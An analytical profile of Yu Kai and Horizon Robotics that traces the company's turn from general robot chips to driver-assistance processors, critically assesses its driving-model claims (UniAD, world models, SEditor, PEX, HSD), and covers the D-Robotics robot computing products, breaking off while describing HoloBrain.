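# Yu Kai on embodied intelligence, robotics and the path to artificial general intelligence

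## Why Yu Kai founded a robot-computing company and began with cars, 1995–2022

Yu Kai (余凯) is a Chinese machine-learning researcher and the founder and chief executive of Horizon Robotics, which designs processors and software for driver assistance in passenger cars. He started the company in 2015 to make computers for robots of every kind, and shifted its focus almost entirely to cars in 2019. In recent years he has also argued publicly about how machines might become generally intelligent and how cars and other robots relate to that goal.

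Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks that humans can. People disagree about whether the definition should include physical skill. Embodied intelligence is intelligence in a machine that senses and acts through a body. In this sense, a car has a body just as a humanoid robot does. The industry contrasts "physical AI", which controls machines, with "digital AI", which works with text, images and software. Both increasingly rely on foundation models, also called large models, which are big neural networks that learn from very broad data. Engineers then adapt these models to many tasks.

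Car automation has a standard scale. At L2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At L3 it drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. An L4 car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and an L5 car could drive anywhere without one.

### From neural networks to Baidu's test car

In 1995, in his second year at university, Yu came across a book on neural networks, programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that improve with data. He decided almost at once to make the subject his career, as he recalled in Baillie Gifford's *Horizon Robotics*, a 2025 podcast. (Baillie Gifford is an investment firm with a stake in Horizon, so the interviewer was friendly.) He studied at Nanjing University, took a doctorate in computer science at Munich, and worked at Siemens, Microsoft and the American laboratory of the Japanese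 company NEC.

In 2010 Yu led the team that won the first ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs label what photographs show. The biography printed with his lecture *The Trend of AI* (2016) also lists a win in an earlier vision contest, PASCAL VOC 2009. Geoffrey Hinton's group won ImageNet in 2012 with a deep neural network, one with many layers, and the method came to dominate the field. Yu also drew a lesson about hardware, because competitors had turned to GPUs, the graphics processors that NVIDIA sold mainly for video games, to raise their scores. He says his own laboratory soon became one of NVIDIA's largest customers for deep learning.

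That laboratory was at Baidu, China's main search company, where Yu led research from April 2012 to June 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Yu Kai*. He set up its Institute of Deep Learning, by his account the first laboratory of its kind in China. His teams used neural networks for voice and image search, to rank web results and to predict which advertisements users would click. In 2013 he started Baidu's autonomous-driving project.

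He had already decided what such a car should be. In July 2014 he told TNW, a technology news site, that Baidu did not call its vehicle driverless. He compared using it to riding a horse, which can find its own way, though the rider can take back control at any moment. He repeated the comparison in April 2023 when Zhou and Cai interviewed him for *C Talk*, a series by the car-industry site Gasgoo, and added that the human remains the master however clever the car becomes. He also traced his interest in cars to his father, an automotive engineer, and to a grandfather in the tyre business in that interview.

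Yu traces his decision to leave Baidu to the test car. In the 2025 podcast, he described opening its trunk and finding a mess of machinery and cables that used a lot of power. After about 30 minutes of driving, the car had to stop to let its computers cool. He wanted to shrink all of it into one small, efficient box, which meant designing a dedicated processor. He says Baidu's executives worked in a software culture and thought investments in hardware were slow to pay off.

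Yu was telling this story ten years later, and it explains his later course very neatly. While still at Baidu, he described other difficulties in South China Morning Post's *Baidu's Yu Kai talks autonomous cars, artificial intelligence and the future* (2015). The car had to hold its route to within 10–20 centimetres. Combining many sensors and recognition systems in one machine was arduous, since avoiding an obstacle and reading a speed-limit sign required entirely different technologies. The team was then testing the car in a garage and planned a highway prototype for later that year. *Ex Baidu deep learning chief sees future in AI* (Ma and Ouynag, 2016) puts his departure right before Baidu's road test. The half-hour runs on the road fit that chronology poorly, unless he meant an earlier vehicle or a private road.

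The story of the overheating car may be simplified, but there is stronger evidence that Yu held the belief behind it early on. In September 2015, three months after he resigned, *Firm on the brink of harnessing a robot brain* (Song, 2015) quoted him as saying that most computer chips "cannot handle very complex tasks". He argued more fully in China Story's *iAsk Leaders* (2018) that software alone would struggle to change the world and that the room for improvement lay in processors that were smaller and used less power.

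### A common computer for robots

Horizon Robotics still displays Yu's founding statement, dated June 2015, in its company profile, *Journey Together*. Yu wrote that an intelligent vehicle or appliance perceives its environment, interacts with people, makes decisions and controls its own actions, and that connecting a device to the internet does not make it intelligent. Horizon, he said, would build deep neural networks into the computers that handled these tasks and become "the 'Wintel' of the robotic era".

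"Wintel" was the nickname for the pairing of Microsoft's Windows with Intel's processors. Hundreds of firms made personal computers, and most bought those two components instead of developing their own. Yu expected the robot industry to develop the same way. He thought that machines with very different bodies would share most of their computing needs, that no manufacturer would want to meet those needs alone, and that whoever supplied the common part would sell to all of them. The company's name referred to this idea. Horizon Robotics stood for "Horizontal platform for Robotics", he explained in January 2019 in 界面新闻's *余凯:中国市场永远存在着不可思议的泡沫*, a bilingual interview on the Chinese news site Jiemian. He thought the goal would take at least 15 years.

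Yu used "robot" broadly in this argument. In 2016 he predicted that by 2025 most consumer electronics would become "robots in broad terms", and one of Horizon's examples was a refrigerator that recognises its owner's face and orders milk. The founding argument was therefore mainly about a market. Yu assumed that deep learning would supply the intelligence and asked who would sell the computer that runs it. He took up the question of whether a machine needs a body to become intelligent only later.

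The second half of the plan was to design chips and algorithms together. A processor running a neural network mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers and fetches those numbers from memory. Engineers who know which networks a chip will run can design its circuits and memory for those operations, so that it does the same work with less power and less delay. Programmers who know the chip can design their networks to make fuller use of its circuits. Horizon named its design the Brain Processing Unit (BPU) and introduced the first version in March 2016.

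Yu also argues that a traditional car-chip company finishes the hardware, waits for others to write software for it, and sees the chip in millions of cars five to ten years later. Horizon had an algorithm team and a chip team working side by side from the start, according to Pandaily's *Inside Horizon Robotics’ Shanghai Launch and the Road Ahead*, a largely admiring profile from April 2025.

A chip specialised for one kind of neural network may be less suited to the next, a problem Coinlive explains well in an unsigned and hostile commentary from 2026. The BPU suited the convolutional networks of 2017–2020, which scan an image with small filters. Carmakers then moved towards transformers, which relate every part of the input to every other part and use memory quite differently. At each such change, a chip designer must either build in new operations, which the next change may make obsolete,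 or leave more of the chip general-purpose and lose some of the efficiency that justified a specialised chip.

This is hard to reconcile with the Wintel comparison, because an Intel processor was valuable for running programs that neither Intel nor Microsoft had written, while a co-designed chip gains its advantage from being built for a known program. Yu came close to conceding the point at a product launch in April 2025. According to the Chinese electronics site Laoyaoba, he described assisted driving as the most complex computing system ever built for a single task, not as a platform for applications. He argued that hardware and software must stay together until L5 driving arrives because cars, unlike phones and personal computers, have no performance to spare. This is a good argument for co-design in cars, but a much weaker one for a common computer in every robot.

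### Appliances first

Cars were in Horizon's plans from the start, since its founding statement mentions vehicles, but only as one product among several. "We will first center on household products," Yu told Song in September 2015, naming home appliances and toys. A year later the company had two platforms, Anderson for the home and Hugo for driver assistance. In August 2017 Yu listed three fields in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*: autonomous cars, smart homes and smart cities, which would consist largely of cameras that could follow customers round a shop. Lawrence Burns of Baillie Gifford, who visited Horizon in 2015, remembers that the company focused on chips and robotics and that assisted driving came later.

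Hardly any of this early business involved robots in the ordinary sense. Until December 2017, Horizon had no chip of its own to sell, and it earned money by fitting other firms' chips into vision modules for makers of air conditioners and similar goods. The robot industry was not yet large enough to need a Wintel-style platform, so Horizon worked in household electronics, cameras and shops instead.

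Before the retreat, Yu explained the choice of cars most clearly in the 2018 interview. Asked why cars, when there are so many kinds of robot, he said he wanted a breakthrough in one area first and that the self-driving car "may be the most difficult of all robot applications". He said it would also do the most for people's daily lives, given the hours they spend driving. He did not say that solving the hardest robot would solve the rest. He had said a moment earlier that he also put urban driving first because the technology would set Horizon apart from other companies and show its worth, and on that reasoning the difficulty helps by keeping competitors out.

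By March 2019, according to the business news site EqualOcean, Yu was saying that fully autonomous driving would not be ready within five years. But China bought 30 million new cars a year, he said, which made driver assistance "a huge market". A supplier could sell L2 driver-assistance systems immediately and improve them while waiting for full autonomy.

### The retreat of 2019

Later that year Horizon gave up its non-automotive business. According to Pandaily, Yu had concluded that the company was spread too thin and was not turning its work into revenue, though the line he closed was its only profitable one. "On the surface I axed a money-maker," he said afterwards, but it freed resources for smart electric vehicles. Horizon must have kept some non-automotive work, because in 2024 it still had a robot-chip business to spin out as D-Robotics.

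Coinlive disputes that this was much of a decision. By its account, Horizon had expanded into cities, shops and homes partly to support a high valuation as a maker of general-purpose AI chips. The pitch succeeded, and in February 2019 investors put in about $600 million at a valuation of $3 billion. But customers in those fields then paid slowly and placed small, scattered orders, each needing its own engineering. Horizon laid off many staff and fell back on cars because its cash might not otherwise have lasted until the next funding round.

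Financial pressure contributed to Horizon's decision to abandon its other businesses but, judging by Yu's figures, did not quite force it. He said in 2025 that Horizon had more than 3 billion yuan in hand when it made the decision, roughly $430 million at the exchange rate of the time. Pandaily puts its losses in those years at tens of millions of dollars annually, so Horizon had several years to choose. But the cash figure is Yu's own, given six years later at a company event, and spending on car chips was bound to rise, so the commentary may be right that Horizon could not have kept every business for long. The commentary's description of the side businesses is also compatible with Yu's, since a business can be profitable on paper while its customers pay late.

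After narrowing its focus, Horizon found buyers. Its Journey 2 processor went into mass-produced cars in June 2020. Late that year, Li Auto, a Chinese maker of electric vehicles, needed to replace its supplier, and by May 2021 it had cars running on Horizon's chips. Shipments passed one million in December 2021, and in October 2022 Volkswagen's software company announced a joint venture with Horizon.

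The company's stated purpose changed with its customers. At the 2025 launch Yu revealed three successive aims: in 2015, to lead the world in edge AI chips, which run AI on the device instead of in a distant data centre; in 2020, to have every car carry Horizon's system; and in 2025, to make driving products that everybody loves to use. He attributed the changes to repeated setbacks. His account of the first aim differs slightly from his 2015 announcement, which was about becoming the Wintel, or the Intel, of robots. When Horizon Robotics applied in March 2024 to list its shares in Hong Kong, its mission and vision were entirely about vehicles.

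*地平线机器人-W* (2025), a Chinese broker's report that recommends the shares, presents Horizon's 2019 retreat as strategy. In its account, Horizon saw that it had to go deep into one sufficiently large field in order to build the general platform later. Yu's recent statements agree. In the 2025 podcast he said that cars were probably the first application of robotics and that the computing in other robots is almost the same, from perception and mapping to decision and control. He added that humanoids would need theoretical advances because they have more joints to manage.

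He may have believed something like this all along, since the 2015 idea of a common computer assumes that the work carries over. But in 2018 and early 2019 he gave difficulty, usefulness and market size as his reasons for choosing cars, not a theory of intelligence. Even in 2023 he was tentative about what would follow. He told Zhou and Cai that once Horizon could build really powerful computers for cars, it could "probably" build them for many other things too, and he called that prospect "Horizon Robotics 2.0".

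## What he concluded from large models and world models in driving, 2023–2026

Two months after that interview, a paper on a driving system called UniAD won a best-paper award at CVPR 2023, the leading computer-vision conference. UniAD marked a change in how engineers build driving software, and its weaknesses help explain Yu's later argument about copying human drivers.

### From separate stages to one trained system

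Most driver-assistance software used to work in stages. One program found cars, people and lane lines in the camera images (perception), another guessed where the cars and people would go (prediction), and a third chose a path (planning). Separate teams could build the stages, but each stage passed on only a summary, such as a box around every car, and the planner could not recover what an earlier stage had missed. End-to-end driving replaces these stages with one trained system that turns sensor input into a path. In the simplest version, engineers train a network to take camera images and reproduce the paths that human drivers took. It is hard to find out why such a network chose a path or to guarantee that the path is safe.

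Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, took a middle course with UniAD. The system still detects and tracks road users, maps the lanes, forecasts movements and estimates which patches of ground will be occupied. But its parts exchange learned lists of numbers, called queries, instead of finished summaries. The parts are also trained together, so training adjusts the earlier ones to reduce errors in the final path. At run time, a last step moves the path away from ground predicted to be occupied.

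On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, UniAD's planned path was on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds, and its collision rate was 0.31%. The figures for ST-P3, an earlier camera-based system, were 2.11 metres and 0.71%. The intermediate tasks contributed to UniAD's results. In a separate comparison, the collision rate was 0.77% for a planner without them and 0.43% for the full system.

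In one of the smaller experiments, which bears directly on Yu's later argument, Hu and colleagues added three components to the planner, two of them meant to avoid collisions. At three seconds ahead, the collision rate fell from 1.64% to 1.05%, even though the planned path was slightly further from the human driver's, at 1.81 metres instead of 1.71.

All of these results are open-loop. The system proposes a path, but the recording continues with what the human driver did, so a small error never puts the car in a worse position. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown UniAD working in a closed loop, where the car goes where the system steers it. When *DriveArena* (2024) ran that test in simulation, UniAD drifted onto the central median in one case and failed to finish a right turn in another, because it did not correct its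 course enough. *UniTeD* (2026) reports a closed-loop driving score of 45.8 for UniAD and 87.3 for a newer model. UniAD is now mostly of historical importance, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point.

Horizon lists UniAD among its own work in an account of a 2024 company event published on Laoyaoba. The paper lists its authors under Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wuhan University and SenseTime, and *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025), a workshop report, names Hongyang Li of the University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai laboratory as the project's leader. However, *Yihan Hu 0001*, an entry in the computer-science index dblp, places the first author at Horizon. Someone from Horizon probably had a substantial part in UniAD, but the company cannot fairly claim it as a Horizon model.

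### The world model and the "interactive game"

Horizon presented its own approach at that event, an open day in August 2024. Yu said there that every company can master end-to-end driving and that the devil is in the details. The technical account that follows comes from Horizon's publicity and is not in Yu's words.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a machine's surroundings will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. One common way to train it is to show a network the first seconds of a recorded scene, have it predict the next few, and adjust it to reduce the difference between its prediction and what happened. A planner can then use the model to test actions without performing them. It gives the model the present scene and a possible action, gets back a predicted scene, feeds that in with the next action, and compares the outcomes after several rounds.

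Horizon's version produces both explicit and implicit information. The explicit part includes the positions of objects and the layout of the road, and a few hand-written safety rules can check the plan against it. The implicit part is a dense set of numbers without human labels, which preserves details that a list of objects would lose. During training, Horizon also uses the world model as a source of correction, alongside simulation and recorded driving. It says the model cut reaction delay by 75%, but does not say how it measured this.

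All this is meant to handle what Horizon calls the "interactive game" (交互式博弈), in the game theory sense that each driver's best move depends on how the others will respond. An experienced driver expects the other car to pull out, rather than waiting to see what happens and then braking hard as a novice does.

Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street with room for only one of them (all the numbers here are illustrative). Our car can wait in a gap and lose 8 seconds, or it can go. If it goes and the other driver gives way, it loses no time. If the other driver keeps coming, our car has to reverse and loses 30 seconds. In recordings of similar streets, 70% of drivers went, so a system that copies the most common choice goes too. But today a van is close behind the other car, and there is only a 40% chance that the other driver will give way. Going would then lose 0.6 × 30 = 18 seconds on average,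 so a system that predicts the other driver's response will wait. It should go only if the other driver is more than about 73% likely to give way.

Our car could also roll forward a metre and watch. If this takes 2 seconds and shows what the other driver intends, the average delay is 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 seconds, which is better than either waiting or going. Our car cannot find this option using a traffic forecast that leaves out its own move.

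A copying system could learn the same behaviour from enough recordings of streets with a van behind the other car. Prediction works better for combinations of circumstances that the recordings lack, but only if the world model is good enough. If the model wrongly estimated the chance of the other driver giving way at 0.9, our car would go because the predicted average loss would be 3 seconds, but the actual average would be 18.

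### Two methods from Horizon's laboratory

Horizon names a generative planner called GPM as a way to learn the game, along with two methods, SEditor and PEX, that its researchers in California had published earlier. SEditor and PEX use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward rather than by having it copy recorded behaviour, as imitation learning does.

SEditor divides the work between two networks, as Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, describe. (This Yu is Haonan Yu, not Yu Kai.) The first network proposes an action â that makes the most progress towards the goal, and the second, the safety editor, produces a correction Δa. The machine then carries out

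a = â + 2Δa,

cut off at the limits of what the controls allow. If −1 is full braking and +1 full acceleration, a proposal of +1 and a correction of −1 give −1, so the editor can overrule the proposal completely. Training rewards the editor for avoiding violations and penalises it for any progress that its correction gives up. The penalty is zero if the corrected action is at least as useful as the proposed one. Because the reward counts expected future violations as well as immediate ones, the editor can learn to step in early, before the machine reaches a state from which nothing can save it.

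The tests were 12 simulated tasks in which a robot navigates clutter, and two simulated car races. The target was at most one violation, such as touching an obstacle, per 2,000 time steps. SEditor scored 1.10 on a combined measure of safety and progress, while the best rival scored 0.67. On some tasks it broke the rules up to 200 times less often than a method without safety limits, with similar success. This is a strong result for a research benchmark but very far from what a road car needs. At ten decisions a second, one violation in 2,000 steps would be one every 200 seconds. SEditor also learns what is dangerous only by making mistakes, so it needs to train in a simulator or another protected setting.

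Engineers would like to train a policy (the rule, here a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation) on recordings first and then improve it by trial and reward, but the second stage often damages what the policy learned in the first. *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Yu, 2023) addresses this with PEX, short for policy expansion, which freezes the first policy and adds a new one beside it. In every situation both policies propose an action, and another network estimates the value Q of each proposal. The system picks proposal i with a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/α), so with a small α it chooses the proposal with the higher estimated value almost every time. This keeps the old skill available and lets the new policy take over wherever it does better.

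Zhang and colleagues tested this on tasks from D4RL, a standard set of simulated control tasks. None of the tasks they used involved road traffic. They trained for a million steps on recorded data and then for another million of live practice. PEX did better overall than the other methods, and its performance dropped clearly when they let the old policy change.

Horizon says that the combination reduced collisions by 50% compared with imitation learning and improved comfort by 20% compared with reinforcement learning. The open-day account describes no test behind either figure and doesn't give the distance driven, the systems compared or the definition of comfort. Neither paper contains the figures. Improvements in both are believable, since imitation learning gives smooth driving and reinforcement learning can teach avoidance, but the percentages have no value as evidence without the test.

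### Is human driving worth copying?

In April 2025 Yu presented HSD (Horizon SuperDrive), the company's assisted-driving system for city streets, and claimed that 99% of human driving data is not worth learning. 42HOW's *What Makes Horizon's Journey 6P Chip a Game Changer?* gives a machine-translated account of his answers to reporters the next morning. He said that data still matters but most human behaviour does not, because 99% of drivers brake, turn and change lanes badly. He cited Tesla, which he said trains on specially chosen drivers and adds reinforcement learning. When asked again, he narrowed the claim to "certain user data". He offered no measurement for the 99%, and the figure is best read as emphasis.

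There is a well-known mathematical reason to distrust copying, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose a copying system makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the recordings cover. After its first mistake it may be somewhere no recorded driver went, and in the worst case it does badly at every step that remains. On a journey of T steps, a mistake at the first step can spoil T steps, one at the second step T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most about

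ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, for example, the limit is about 0.5 bad steps on a journey of 100 steps and about 50 on a journey of 1,000, so making the journey ten times as long raises the limit a hundredfold. This is the worst case, and a system that can recover from its mistakes does much better. UniAD's failures in closed-loop simulation look like the same problem.

The proof supports Yu's turn to reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from the results of its own mistakes, but not the reason he gave, because errors can build up in this way even when the recorded driver is perfect. Choosing only excellent drivers could make the problem worse, since they rarely get into bad positions and so rarely show how to get out of them. Zhang and colleagues name poor data as a separate weakness of imitation, and Yu has a point there, because a system that copies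 clumsy braking will also brake clumsily.

His claim also needs a qualification he did not state. A car that predicts what other drivers will do must learn how ordinary people drive, including those who drive badly. Driving that Horizon would not want HSD to copy is therefore still useful for training its world model.

### Scaling, and deliberation that becomes habit

Yu also said that the scaling law in driving is only beginning. A scaling law is a regular improvement in a model's performance as its size, data and computing power increase. He expected driving to need more computing power for another decade, with gains eventually slowing, and he warned that going from 90 to 100 percent would be exceedingly hard. He may well be right, but he showed no curve of performance against model size, and Horizon makes its money from the computers that larger models need. He said L3 driving would require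 500 to more than 1,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), L4 over 2,000 and L5 over 5,000. Horizon's best chip at the time offered 560.

Yu's most theoretical claim was about System 1 and System 2, psychology's terms for fast, habitual response and slow deliberation. He said the real System 2 in driving is interactive reinforcement learning, the game between road users. Some driving systems pair a fast network with a slower vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Yu accepted that a language model can improve a driving system, but he disagreed with the makers of these systems, who call the slower model System 2. He expected System 1 and System 2 both to persist, with System 1 gradually absorbing much of System 2, much as drivers deliberate over a manoeuvre as novices and perform it by instinct once they are experienced.

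This does happen in machine learning. A system can find a good response over millions of simulated attempts and store it in a network that produces it at once. SEditor, for example, trains an editor that corrects actions directly, whereas earlier methods often solved a small optimisation problem for each correction. But reinforcement learning is a way of training, and a policy trained with it may not deliberate at all when it makes decisions on the road. In a situation unlike any in its training, the car would still need to compare possible futures on the spot rather than rely on habit. Yu's argument is convincing for encounters that recur, such as merging, but weaker for the rare ones that keep a car from L4.

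### The case for language

Those rare situations are the main argument for using language in driving models. A model trained on text and pictures from across the internet may correctly interpret a hand-written detour sign even if no recorded drive contains one. It can also take instructions and explain its decisions in words. In CVPR's *Insights into Top Paper Nominee* (2023), UniAD's developers called their system a first step towards a large driving model with visual and language understanding.

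The usual form of this idea is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and language and outputs actions. Research on it remains active. *NativeDrive* (November 2026) cites one paper with "VLA Beats VA" in its title (VA is the version without language) and another that trains on language first and then applies reinforcement learning. The second design suggests that Yu's contrast is too sharp. A language model could supply general knowledge while reinforcement learning teaches the car to deal with other drivers, which is consistent with his own remark that language models improve driving.

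The Chinese carmaker XPeng has since moved closer to Yu's position. Its second-generation VLA no longer turns what it sees into language before acting, a step that takes time and loses details of distance and speed. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in an interview on KrASIA, an Asian business site, that the system still uses a language, though not a human one, and that engineers can decode its reasoning, for instance to see why it did not turn left. XPeng's change suggests that a driving system need not put what it sees into human words before acting. It is little help in judging whether language is useful in training, or whether reinforcement learning should be called System 2.

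### The forecasts and HSD in 2026

At the April 2025 launch, Yu predicted that L3 would be widespread by 2028, L4 would follow by 2030 and L5 would arrive by 2035. In the Baillie Gifford podcast that year, he spoke of hands-off driving for the daily commute in three years, eyes-off in five and minds-off in ten, meaning people could sleep while the car drove.

The dates in the two lists match, but the levels differ slightly. Driving with hands off and eyes on the road is still L2, while L3 already allows eyes off. The lists are consistent if L3 begins in limited areas and "eyes off" means nearly everywhere. Yu defines L3 in a similar way, as a car with L2 assistance everywhere that can also drive at L4 standard inside a clear boundary such as Beijing's Fourth Ring Road. He wants to put many L2 cars on the road first, check their record, and only then draw the boundary and add backup systems.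 He Xiaopeng thinks L3 has no future and expects only L2 and L4.

Yu is more cautious about robotaxis. He said in the podcast that he did not expect them to succeed in 2025 or 2026, and he told reporters in April that L4 companies' systems still cost too much. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in parts of several cities, so his doubt makes sense only if by success he meant wide coverage and profit.

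HSD reached customers' cars in 2025. By April 2026 it was handling more than 40% of its users' driving distance, according to Gasgoo's *Smart EV 2026* (2026), and Yu aimed to pass 50% that year. He also planned more than 10 million units within three to five years and a tenfold rise in the distance HSD covers in cities between human interventions, though he gave no starting figure for that rise. The 40% share is a sign that people find the system useful, but it does not measure safety, because a driver is supervising all the time.

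His tone changed during 2026. In June he urged companies to stop obsessing over technical jargon and show the value they create, according to Gasgoo's *China Auto Chongqing Summit* (2026). In September he told 刘 (2026), in *地平线CEO余凯：全球自动驾驶核心技术供应商最终或仅剩两至三家*, that autonomous driving was "far from" a reality (远未实现). He said that assisted driving could not yet take over responsibility from the driver, and that customers would naturally pay by the month or the mile only when the technology reached about L4. Horizon ranked second in chips for city driving assistance in Chinese-brand cars in the first half of 2026, with a 22.8% share, and spent 2.76 billion yuan on research against revenue of 2.06 billion.

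None of this contradicts the forecasts, whose first date is more than a year away. But Yu said in April 2025 that Horizon should move to L3 only after collecting enough operating statistics to establish safety, and the usage figures he gave in 2026 are not that kind of statistic.

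## D-Robotics and the move from cars to other robots, 2024–2026

On 5 September that year, at the Yabuli forum, a gathering of Chinese entrepreneurs, Yu repeated his founding idea that cars and robots should share one computing standard, one kind of chip and one operating system. He said cars came first because they were already a huge industry before the robot industry had developed. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, he counts driver assistance, and even a car's interaction with the people inside it, as robot computing.

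### What a car and a humanoid have in common

Yu argues for moving from cars to robots because both need perception, mapping, decision and control. When he presented this argument to Baillie Gifford in 2025, he also acknowledged its limits. Humanoids have more degrees of freedom than cars, so he thought they would need new theory, and they must carry a compact battery. He said that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and that today's computers use too much energy by comparison. He expected progress to continue over the next 10 to 20 years, perhaps with an entirely different, more biological computer design.

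That last remark fits poorly with the plan for a common chip. If humanoids need a different kind of computer, the chips in today's cars will at best be an early version of it.

A degree of freedom is one independent way a machine can move. A driver mainly controls two things, steering and speed. The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that Horizon uses in its experiments, has 29 degrees of freedom, roughly one for each motorised joint. If a controller chose among ten settings for every control, a car would have 10², or 100, combinations at each moment and the G1 would have 10²⁹. No real controller lists every combination, and most would be useless, but checking a modest set of candidate actions one by one is far more practical for a car than for the G1.

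A humanoid's joints also affect each other. When it raises an arm, its balance shifts and the legs have to compensate. A car can usually brake to a stop if the situation is unclear, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall over. Driving also mostly involves avoiding contact with objects, while a task like folding a shirt requires it. The similarity Yu describes is therefore stronger in perception than in control.

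### What D-Robotics sells

Horizon spun out D-Robotics in 2024 to supply computers to robot makers. Its Chinese name, Digua (地瓜), means sweet potato. Although Yu still speaks of Horizon incubating the company and Horizon's publicity calls it a division, D-Robotics raises its own money. It raised $100 million in May 2025, $120 million in March 2026 and $150 million in April 2026. Yu said at Yabuli that its latest round valued it at more than $3 billion.

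D-Robotics' cheaper products are for hobbyists, students and makers of simple machines. One is the RDK X3, a small developer board with 5 TOPS of computing power that fits the same connectors as the Raspberry Pi hobby computer. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Quectel Launches New Smart Robotic Computing Module* (2026) describes a ready-made module that uses the Sunrise 5, a 10-TOPS chip. Like driving systems, the module runs bird's-eye-view models, which combine camera images into an overhead map, and occupancy models, which estimate which spaces are full.

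For more capable robots, D-Robotics offers the RDK S100, a kit from June 2025 meant to combine a robot's reasoning and motor control on one chip, according to KrASIA's *As robots get smarter, D-Robotics ships an SoC kit*. The higher-end S600 has 560 TOPS and 18 general-purpose A78AE processor cores, according to Gasgoo's *Shanghai Humanoid Robot's Linglong 2.0 to Start Application Verification in Q3*. In April 2025, 42HOW listed the same TOPS, core count and core type for Horizon's Journey 6P car chip. Arm, which designs the cores, developed the AE versions for cars. The two products are probably closely related, and if so, the S600 is the best evidence that one chip design can serve both cars and robots.

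Robot developers have found uses for it. The S600 powers Linglong 2.0, a humanoid that universities use for research on walking. X Square Robot plans to run its model for household robots on the chip, and BeingBeyond, another developer of robot models, has one running there at nearly 20 frames a second, according to Gasgoo's *D-Robotics, BeingBeyond Forge Strategic Partnership*. These are development projects and partnerships, so they show that the chip can do the work but say little about sales.

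The established customers make simpler products. Horizon Robotics' *Horizon Together Summit 2025* (2026), a company account of an event in December 2025, lists Narwal's robot vacuum cleaners, Vita Power's robot dogs and a panoramic drone from Insta360. At the event, Yu claimed that D-Robotics had more than 100 products on the market and over 100,000 developers. He also called D-Robotics China's largest computing platform for consumer robots, though eight months earlier he had dismissed current robot vacuums as too simple.

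"We don't build robots," Yu told reporters in April 2025. He said the most important uses of robots may not have appeared yet and that nobody can predict whose technology will break through, so he wanted D-Robotics to be every developer's first choice before any breakthrough came. His model was CUDA, the programming system that NVIDIA built for its processors long before AI made it valuable. Yu did not give a commercial reason, but a robot maker might also hesitate to buy its main computer from a competitor.

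NVIDIA is pursuing the same developers. In June 2026 it announced a research system that combines Unitree's H2 humanoid with NVIDIA's robot computer, AI models and simulation software, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). Yu told reporters in 2025 that no company could catch up with CUDA in data centres and that Horizon's strategy was to operate where there was no competition. At Yabuli he named NVIDIA as the main rival in both robots and cars.

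He had also argued in 2025 that Horizon could concentrate on a limited set of computing operations, because driving and robotics both consist essentially of perception, motion and decisions. Horizon's next processor design, Riemann, broadens that set. Yu unveiled this fourth generation of the BPU in December 2025 as the company's "ultimate architecture" for general-purpose robots. Horizon says it supports over ten times as many high-precision operations as before and runs large language models with five times the energy efficiency. It also handles floating-point numbers throughout. The first BPU relied on fixed-point numbers, which take little computation to process but cover a narrower range of values.

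The company gives no test conditions for these figures. If they are accurate, Riemann is a better candidate for a common robot computer than the earlier BPUs, though it may lose some of the efficiency they gained from specialising.

### HoloMotion: learning to move

At the same event Yu announced two open-source models for robots. HoloMotion controls whole-body movement, and HoloBrain handles spatial perception and moving objects with arms and hands.

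HoloMotion does not decide what to do. Someone gives it a movement to copy, perhaps a recorded dance or the live motions of a person in a sensor suit, and it works out how the robot can follow without falling. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, describe the process. Fifty times a second, the model receives the robot's joint angles, speeds and tilt, along with the desired movement for the next ten steps, or a fifth of a second. It then chooses a target angle q* for every joint. A simple controller turns each target into a twisting force:

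τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d v,

where q is the joint's present angle, v is its speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed strengths. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it does not overshoot.

The model learned by reinforcement learning in 8,192 simulated environments running at once. It earned reward for matching the reference movement and lost reward for jerky actions or pushing joints past their limits. The team varied friction, weight and delays, and gave the robot random shoves, so that the model would also work on a real robot. Training took about six days on 64 NVIDIA processors. More than 2,000 hours of the movement data came from ordinary videos of people, and the rest was mostly motion capture.

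Its network has about 400 million parameters but uses only 7 million at each step. It contains 1,024 small "expert" networks, and a router picks two of them based on the requested movement. When the router also received the robot's own state as input, small differences between the simulator and reality made it switch experts erratically, and the real robot became unstable.

In simulated tests on five collections of movements absent from its training, HoloMotion-1's body parts were on average 125 millimetres from where they should have been, compared with 228 for Sonic, the best rival. HoloMotion-1 had more data, a larger network and a different design, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped. Its success rate was 97.6%, against Sonic's 95.6%, but success required only that the robot's height stay within 25 centimetres of the reference. A real G1 also danced, crawled and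 performed martial-arts kicks without further training, though Chen and colleagues present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

In its account of the December event, Horizon credits HoloMotion with sophisticated control "across diverse terrains". The May 2026 technical report lists stairs, slopes and uneven ground as future work, along with following natural-language instructions and controlling other robot bodies.

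### HoloBrain: learning to handle objects

HoloBrain is a vision-language-action model, the same type as XPeng's driving system. Lin, Lin and colleagues built the first version from three parts, which they describe in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026). A vision-language model interprets the instruction and the camera images. A "spatial enhancer" then locates objects in three dimensions, and an action network plans the next movements of every joint.

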